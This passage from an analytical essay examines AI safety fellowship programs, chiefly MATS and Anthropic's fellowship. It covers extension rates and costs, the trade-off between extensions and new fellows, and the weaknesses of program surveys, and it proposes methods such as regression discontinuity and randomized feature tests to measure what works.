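The 48% is calculated from the length of each phase and the number of fellows in it. The 60% is MATS's own estimate, which fits a 12-week main phase followed by a six-month extension for three-quarters of fellows. If those fellows stayed for a year instead, the extension would make up 76%.

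MATS describes its acceptance rate for extensions inconsistently. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS says that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, but in its call for winter 2027, it says that over 80% of fellows who apply for one do. The later wording matches MATS's current FAQ. If 75% of a cohort continues and MATS accepts 80% of applicants, about 94% of fellows must apply, compared with 79% in 2024. Fellows have more reason to apply now that they don't have to find their own funding.

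### Whether the main phase is now a trial

For most fellows, the main phase is now the shorter part of MATS. It also seems to serve as a trial period, since MATS offers the extension to fellows who "demonstrate strong research potential" in the main phase (*Winter 2026*).

Anthropic once made extensions more explicitly conditional. Between its six-month pilot and its current four-month program, it advertised a program of about two months, with four more for fellows whose progress and performance were good enough.

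A trial makes sense if applications poorly predict who will do well, as MATS's selection data suggest. It lets a program take a chance on an unusual applicant, because a fellow who does poorly gets three months of support instead of nine.

But a fellow who gives up a job in another country can't know whether they will need to look for a new one in three months or in nine. The review also adds to the pressure to choose a low-risk project.

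At MATS, the trial isn't very strict. In a cohort of 100, about 94 fellows would apply for an extension and 75 would get one. The 19 rejected applicants would have little time to make other plans, because extensions usually start about two weeks after the main phase.

Bridge funding, which supports someone until their next job or grant, could help them. Three months of the extension stipend, without compute or housing, would cost $23,040 per person, or about $438,000 for all 19. That is less than MATS would spend on stipends and compute for five six-month extensions. MATS doesn't advertise such payments for fellows, though it promises four to eight weeks of "transition support" to people who finish its Residency. Some of the money would go to people who would have found work quickly anyway, so MATS might limit it to fellows without savings or another offer.

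### Jobs with the host and second fellowships

Anthropic can offer its fellows a job, which MATS mostly can't. Anthropic says that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. In an advertisement for economics and policy fellows, it says that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer.

This is a much better result than MATS's extension fellows had with AI companies in 2024, but the programs aren't directly comparable. Anthropic looks for people who want to work there and don't need visa sponsorship. The company has also grown quickly since its program began.

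Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's fellows don't get jobs there and have to find something else. Anthropic says it has helped many of them work on safety at other organizations, but doesn't say how many. A program that depends on one employer is also vulnerable to changes in that employer's hiring. MATS fellows can look for jobs with mentors from many organizations, though few of those organizations can hire as many people as Anthropic.

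Some fellows instead join another fellowship. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs. Of these fellows, 72 (11.1%) later did another fellowship. The share was 20.2% for ERA, 14.9% for Pivotal and 6.9% for MATS.

Clay thinks this doesn't seem very efficient. One commenter disagreed, arguing that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. A second fellowship can serve as an informal extension, but the fellow has to apply again, perhaps move to another city, and usually start over with a new mentor. That is wasteful for someone halfway through a good project, though it may be just what someone needs after discovering they chose the wrong subject.

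MATS's longer extensions may explain why so few of its alumni join another program. But MATS is also better known than most other programs, so its alumni may have less to gain from a second fellowship. ERA and Pivotal offer extensions too, so extensions alone are less likely to explain the difference. The data leave out fellowships that people didn't list on LinkedIn.

When a program doesn't offer an extension, it matters more that fellows use the main phase to finish something they can show employers, as LASR Labs requires its teams to do.

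### Help with finding work

MATS and SPAR hold career fairs, which are a cheap way to introduce fellows to employers. But fellows in the 2024 extension had already met researchers at several organizations, and many still struggled to find the jobs they wanted. Of the sixteen who answered a survey near the end, at least 60% worried about whether they had enough technical skill or experience. One concern was that leading AI companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience. After the main phase, one fellow told Rocket and colleagues that they didn't know what interviews for research jobs at these companies tested. Another hadn't had time to practice for coding interviews.

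Practice interviews would help with two of these problems, and an honest assessment of a fellow's chances would help with the rest, but a career fair solves none of them. MATS said fellows commonly got into difficulty when they had no good backup plan, so it wanted to offer regular career coaching, help with applications, and early support for people at particular risk because of visa problems or skill gaps. Research managers had encouraged fellows to think about careers during the extension, but had no formal process for it.

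Coaching wouldn't cost much compared with the extension. Five hours for each of the 36 fellows would total 180 hours, a little over a month of one employee's time. Coaching might stop a fellow from spending six months pursuing a single job they were unlikely to get, though it can't create more jobs.

Finding work in the field may have become harder since 2024. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. In its call for winter 2027, it reported 75% for those who graduated before 2026. If the earlier figure still holds for the older alumni, fewer than 75% of those who graduated in 2025 work in the field. But they have had less time to find a job, so their share may rise.

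### A salaried job for up to two years

MATS has created the Residency for experienced researchers who don't fit into an existing organization. It will accept up to 30 residents a year and pay each of them $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with health insurance, a retirement plan and no fixed limit on compute. By comparison, the extension stipend of $7,680 a month comes to about $92,000 a year. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

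Applicants choose one of three tracks, which the table summarizes from MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*.

| Track | Who it is for | Length | Particular support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Experienced people moving into AI safety or changing their focus within it | 6–24 months | A "Placement Desk" that tracks openings and provides referral letters |
| Anchor | Independent safety researchers who want time for a long project | 1–2 years | Dedicated compute and operations staff |
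| Incubation | Founders of a new research agenda, and possibly an organization | 6–24 months | A workshop on funding after the first 12 weeks |

Each track meets a different need. A professor may have useful expertise but no published safety research, and may be unable to leave home for a fellowship. A good independent researcher may not want a PhD, or may want to expand a project without becoming a manager. A founder may need a year to find out whether an idea works before asking donors to support an organization.

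The Bridge track is also open to MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which describes several people from the 2024 extension. But it requires an existing research record, so it won't help a fellow still finishing a first paper. The Residency has 30 places a year across all three tracks, so it can't be the usual next step for fellows. MATS suggests that people who mainly need money or compute consider a grant.

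MATS wants residents to take risks on long projects, but it will review every track every 12 weeks, the length of the fellowship's main phase. If reviewers expect a result each time, residents will have the same reason as fellows to choose low-risk projects. MATS says it doesn't want an arbitrary writing schedule to interfere with Anchor residents' work. Incubation applicants have to state in advance what would make them stop or change direction. Those criteria seem a better basis for a review than the number of papers.

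### One extension or three new fellows

Longer extensions leave less money for new fellows. Under the MATS call for autumn 2026, a new fellow could receive $13,000 a month in stipend and compute for ten weeks, or $32,500 if MATS counts four weeks to a month. A fellow in the extension could receive $15,680 a month, or $94,080 over six months. Excluding housing, travel and staff, one six-month extension costs about as much as 2.9 new fellows.

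Suppose a program has $10.3 million, enough for 100 new fellows and 75 six-month extensions. Suppose also that mentors spend an hour a week on each new fellow and half an hour on each fellow in an extension. The table shows what the program could do with the same money if it offered fewer extensions.

| Extensions | New fellows | Total weeks of fellows' work | Mentor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100 | 2,950 | 1,975 |
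| 50 | 172 | 3,020 | 2,370 |
| 25 | 244 | 3,090 | 2,765 |
| 0 | 317 | 3,170 | 3,170 |

The total amount of work hardly changes, so the main choice is how many people to divide it among. With 317 fellows, the program would have more than three times as many chances to find someone exceptional. But each fellow would spend a larger share of their time settling in and choosing a project, and nobody would have support to continue after ten weeks.

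Counting publications doesn't clearly favor extensions. If 75% of extension fellows publish, as in 2024, that would be 56 of the 75. If only 20% of fellows without an extension publish, the first program would have about 61 fellows who published and the last about 63. At any higher rate for fellows without an extension, ending extensions would produce more publishing fellows. However, the extra months probably lead to better papers, and this comparison counts a blog post the same as a conference paper.

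Extensions look better when mentor time is considered, because replacing all of them with new fellows would require 60% more mentor time, and mentors are already hard to find. It would also send many more beginners to employers who already struggle to supervise the ones they have. A fellow who has spent nine months on research is closer to being able to guide others.

These are good reasons to keep extensions, but not necessarily to give one to 80% of applicants. The program should compare the weakest applicant it would accept for an extension with the next three people on its waiting list. Cutting extensions from 75 to 50 would make room for 72 new fellows and take 20% more mentor time, which may be a reasonable trade in a year when good mentors are available.

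Shorter extensions would also save money. MATS offers 6 or 12 months, but a fellow who only needs to run two more experiments and submit a paper might finish in three. A three-month extension would cost $47,040, and the savings would pay for one new fellow and most of another half-place. Fellows with a new direction to explore could still apply for six months.

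## How far program retrospectives can show what works

Organizers who have to choose between one six-month extension and three new fellows have so far had mostly surveys to help them judge which achieves more. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews the published results of 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs, ERA and AI Safety Camp. None had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims.

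Some of the most impressive figures are published with the least explanation. According to Thomas-Walters, LASR Labs has never published a retrospective, and has reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. MATS and ARENA publish fuller reports, with more modest figures and some discussion of limitations. Because MATS publishes more than most programs, it is also easier to criticize.

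### What MATS measures

The table gives an example of each common kind of evidence. The first four come from Rocket and colleagues' retrospective on winter 2023–24, and the last two from MATS's 2024 alumni survey.

| Evidence | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Mentors' average likelihood to recommend MATS was 8.2 out of 10 | People can enjoy a program that changes little |
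| Self-rated skills | Fellows' research taste rose by 1.35 points | Fellows may judge themselves more harshly as they learn |
| Mentor ratings | Average research taste was 7.2 out of 10 halfway through | Mentors may rate their general impression |
| Money valuations | The median fellow valued research management at $1,000 | The payment is imaginary |
| Publications | 68% had published alignment research | A forum post counts the same as a conference paper |
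| Jobs | 78% were doing alignment research | Many might have done so anyway |

Fellows rated their own skills at the start and end of the program. Rocket and colleagues described several points on each scale, which makes the answers easier to compare. For research taste, a 5 meant that fellows could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction, and a 10 meant that they could lead a research team. Some ratings still fell. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows may have realized they had overrated themselves at the start. By the same reasoning, a fellow whose rating stays at 6 may have learned a lot.

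Mentors should have steadier standards than fellows because they have seen more research. But MATS found that a single "overall quality" factor explained 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow tends to rate everything about them highly. If ratings of research taste rose after MATS changed how fellows choose their questions, the rise might reflect mentors being happier with their fellows in general rather than better research taste.

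### Who answers alumni surveys

The 2024 survey went to alumni of the first four MATS rounds, and 72 people (46%) completed it. Of these, 82% called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of the program, and 72% said the same of mentorship. This doesn't show that MATS could manage with less mentoring, because the difference is about seven people, and many fellows presumably came for the mentors, so a program with worse mentors would have different peers too.

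The low response rate matters more for the jobs figure. If the 72 respondents are 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and 56 of the respondents (78%) said they were doing alignment research. The true share among all alumni could range from 36%, if none of the other 85 were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, and the true share is probably below 78%, since people who have left the field have less reason to answer.

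Another result depends on whether a few late answers are counted. MATS first reported that 7% of alumni were working on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. The original count included some people who had joined MATS too late to be part of the survey. The corrected figure also leaves out two capabilities workers from the first four rounds who answered in September 2024, after MATS had stopped counting. MATS argues that adding them would be misleading unless it added the other late answers too. This is fair, but MATS still knew of three alumni working on capabilities.

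In 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey. In an unsigned working analysis from May 2026, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound. All ten respondents whose latest round was winter 2023–24 had published something, but 63 people took part in that round. Among respondents from summer 2025, only 12 of 33 had published, most likely because they had barely finished the main phase.

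The analysis also has some errors. MATS concludes that alumni mostly credit connections and a stronger résumé, and mention skills less often. But its own table shows 32 mentions of better research or technical skills, 30 of a stronger résumé and 24 of connections. Another table lists 94% of one group of recent fellows at AI safety organizations and 100% of the same group at leading AI companies. An employer such as Anthropic could count as both, but it is hard to believe that all of these fellows worked at a leading AI company. MATS should check the job figures before anyone relies on them.

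### What alumni can't know

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because MATS combined the two answers, we can't tell how many respondents chose "probably". Alumni also have to guess what they would have done without the program. In summer 2023, MATS asked fellows to compare the program with what they would otherwise have done, and 17 of the 60 answered. All 17 thought that they would have spent the time less usefully. But people who have just moved to Berkeley and worked hard for two months are unlikely to want to conclude that they should have stayed at home.

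Fellows' expectations before they start may be a better guide. At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, 24% of fellows thought that if they weren't in MATS, they would probably be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% thought they would probably be doing it with one. So perhaps a third of the cohort would have been working on AI safety that winter anyway, though MATS may still have helped them do it better or sooner. Commenting on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd said MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have got there without it.

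Like the stipend survey, any survey of participants leaves out the people a program kept away, such as those who couldn't move to Berkeley or work 40 hours a week. If MATS asked its fellows whether working in person was a good idea, it would hear only from people who had been able to do so.

### Four changes in one winter

Between summer 2023 and winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend, replaced optional coaching with research managers, moved its office to the campus where fellows lived, and replaced a standard course with strategy discussions. It also lengthened the main phase by two weeks, and most of the mentors were new.

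Fewer fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle by the end of that winter, but it is hard to tell why, because research managers, the extra two weeks and the new mentors could all have helped.

It is just as hard to tell whether the new campus was an improvement. Fellows valued it about as much, relative to the rest of the program, as earlier fellows had valued their offices. An equal rating could mean that the campus was better than the old offices if the rest of the program had improved, as Rocket and colleagues point out, or that it was worse if the rest had declined.

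MATS had good reason to make these changes together, because fixing only one of four known problems to get cleaner data would have left the other three in place.

### Better programs or better applicants

A comparison of alumni jobs mostly shows whom each program admitted. Suppose one program admits 100 people, of whom 75 would have entered the field anyway, and raises the number to 80. Another admits 100 people, of whom 20 would have entered anyway, and raises the number to 40. The first program's success rate is twice as high, but the second has added four times as many people to the field (20 rather than 5).

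Economists face the same selection problem when they study universities. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compared matched applicants to study the effects of attending a selective college. For men, the apparent advantage of a more selective college disappeared once the study controlled for selection. Fellowship organizers could try something similar, for example by following people who had offers from both MATS and Astra and comparing those who chose each program.

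The same effect may occur at MATS. Thomas-Walters argues that the 30% of alumni who would have attended without a stipend are the most likely to have entered the field on their own.

Another difficulty is that two programs can count the same person as a success. Of the 647 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay's study of nine fellowships, 139 had done more than one fellowship. Clay estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, which is close to what MATS reports. This estimate is rough because Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and could include only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn.

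Even the group that a percentage describes can differ between a program's own announcements. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives MATS's figure of about 80% for all alumni, but a MATS mailing-list announcement for the same round gives it only for those who graduated before 2025.

Finally, an alumnus who gets a job may have taken it from someone equally good. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything about this. To find out, organizers would have to ask employers who they would have hired instead.

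### Following people who just missed out

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above the admission line with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Applicants with slightly higher scores may do slightly better even without the program, but if the share who later work in AI safety jumps at the line, the program is the likely cause. Thomas-Walters would measure whether each applicant is working full-time in the field 18 months after the admission decision. Staff can often find this on LinkedIn without running a survey.

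MATS would have to choose the right cutoff, and the score applicants needed to reach the mentors for summer 2026 wouldn't work well. According to MATS, mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers who reached them, so applicants just above this cutoff were hardly more likely to become fellows than those just below it. Some applicants also reached the mentors without the required score, as MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* explains.

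A better comparison would be between the last people to get an offer in each stream and the first people on its waiting list. Some people on the waiting lists will have joined other fellowships, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than an applicant's next option, rather than how much better it is than nothing. MATS already records papers and citations for five rounds of fellows, according to its *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, and could do the same for people on the waiting lists.

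Applicants sent in their information to get a place, not to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal basis for using their data, and adding a consent box to future application forms.

An organizer at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that this method shows only how much a program helps the weakest people it admits. In a group of 15, the top three may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and no rejected applicant is comparable to them. This is a good objection to judging a whole program by the result, but the result is still the right evidence for deciding how large a cohort should be, because an extra place goes to someone near the admission cutoff.

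MATS could also admit its strongest applicants as usual and draw lots for the last places. If 40 applicants were about equally qualified for the last 20 places, those admitted and those rejected would differ only by chance.

### Testing one feature in a cohort of 120

A program can also test a single feature without turning anyone away. For instance, MATS could randomly assign 60 of 120 fellows to meet their research manager every week and the other 60 to meet theirs every two weeks.

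Sixty people is a small group. If every fellow had a 75% chance of ending up in AI safety, however often they met their manager, the two groups would differ by at least five percentage points more than half the time by chance alone.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. By that standard, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

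7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the feature. To detect a rise from 75% to 85%, MATS would need 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 247 fellows in each group. The table gives totals for both groups together. For mentor ratings, it assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Outcome | Without the feature | With the feature | Fellows needed | Rounds of 120 |
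|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety after 18 months | 75% | 93% | About 120 | 1 |
| Works in AI safety after 18 months | 75% | 85% | About 500 | 5 |
| Works in AI safety after 18 months | 75% | 80% | About 2,200 | 19 |
| Average mentor rating | 7.3 | 8.1 | About 110 | 1 |
| Average mentor rating | 7.3 | 7.8 | About 280 | 3 |

A ten-point rise in employment would be an excellent result for a change in meetings, but detecting it would take five rounds, plus 18 months to see what happened to the last fellows. Attending the program at all may have a much larger effect. If half of the applicants who just missed out entered the field anyway, comparing 60 of them with 60 fellows could detect an increase to 74% among the fellows. A full regression discontinuity analysis would need more people because it also has to estimate how outcomes rise with applicants' scores.

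Fellows who live together share advice, so those with fewer meetings might get some of the benefit of more frequent meetings secondhand. MATS could reduce this spillover by assigning whole streams, rather than individual fellows, to either weekly or less frequent meetings. But fellows in the same stream tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. With three fellows per stream and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, MATS would need 40% more fellows to get the same precision as with individual assignment.

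Staggering a change is often easier. MATS could hire managers with research experience for half of its streams in one round and for the rest in the next. Suppose the average rating rises from 7.3 to 7.8 in the first half of the streams and from 7.3 to 7.5 in the other half. The 0.2 increase in streams without the new managers probably comes from something else about the round, which leaves 0.3 for the managers. Ruling out chance would still take several rounds. But MATS now runs three rounds a year, so the second group would wait only about four months for a change that seemed to work.

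### Why organizers haven't done this

Kidd gave several reasons in the discussion of the audit. Advanced AI may arrive within a few years, so every cohort counts, and even slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might not accept someone picked at random. The most important results, such as new organizations, often take 6 to 18 months to appear, and early signs can mislead. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has studied MATS's impact in detail but hasn't published its findings.

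Kidd would prefer evaluations by a capable independent team to those by programs or their funders, but thinks such a team would need expertise in AI safety strategy, which is scarce.

These are strong reasons not to choose fellows by lottery, but much weaker reasons not to look up what happened to people on old waiting lists. As Thomas-Walters replied, looking them up wouldn't make any cohort worse or require a mentor to take anyone they hadn't chosen. MATS also wouldn't have to wait for results, because people who just missed the summer 2024 round made other plans more than two years ago.

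Another commenter worried that a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. To prevent this, Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in should then record the outcomes.

Without a comparison group, retrospectives are most useful for finding problems. If half of the fellows want fewer discussions, or 11 out of 60 never book a coaching session, organizers can see that something could be better. Testimony can also be convincing when the effect is large and the person giving it is well placed to judge. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without the program. That is better evidence of impact than a high satisfaction score, though it doesn't show whether the mentors,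 the stipend or the other fellows made the difference.
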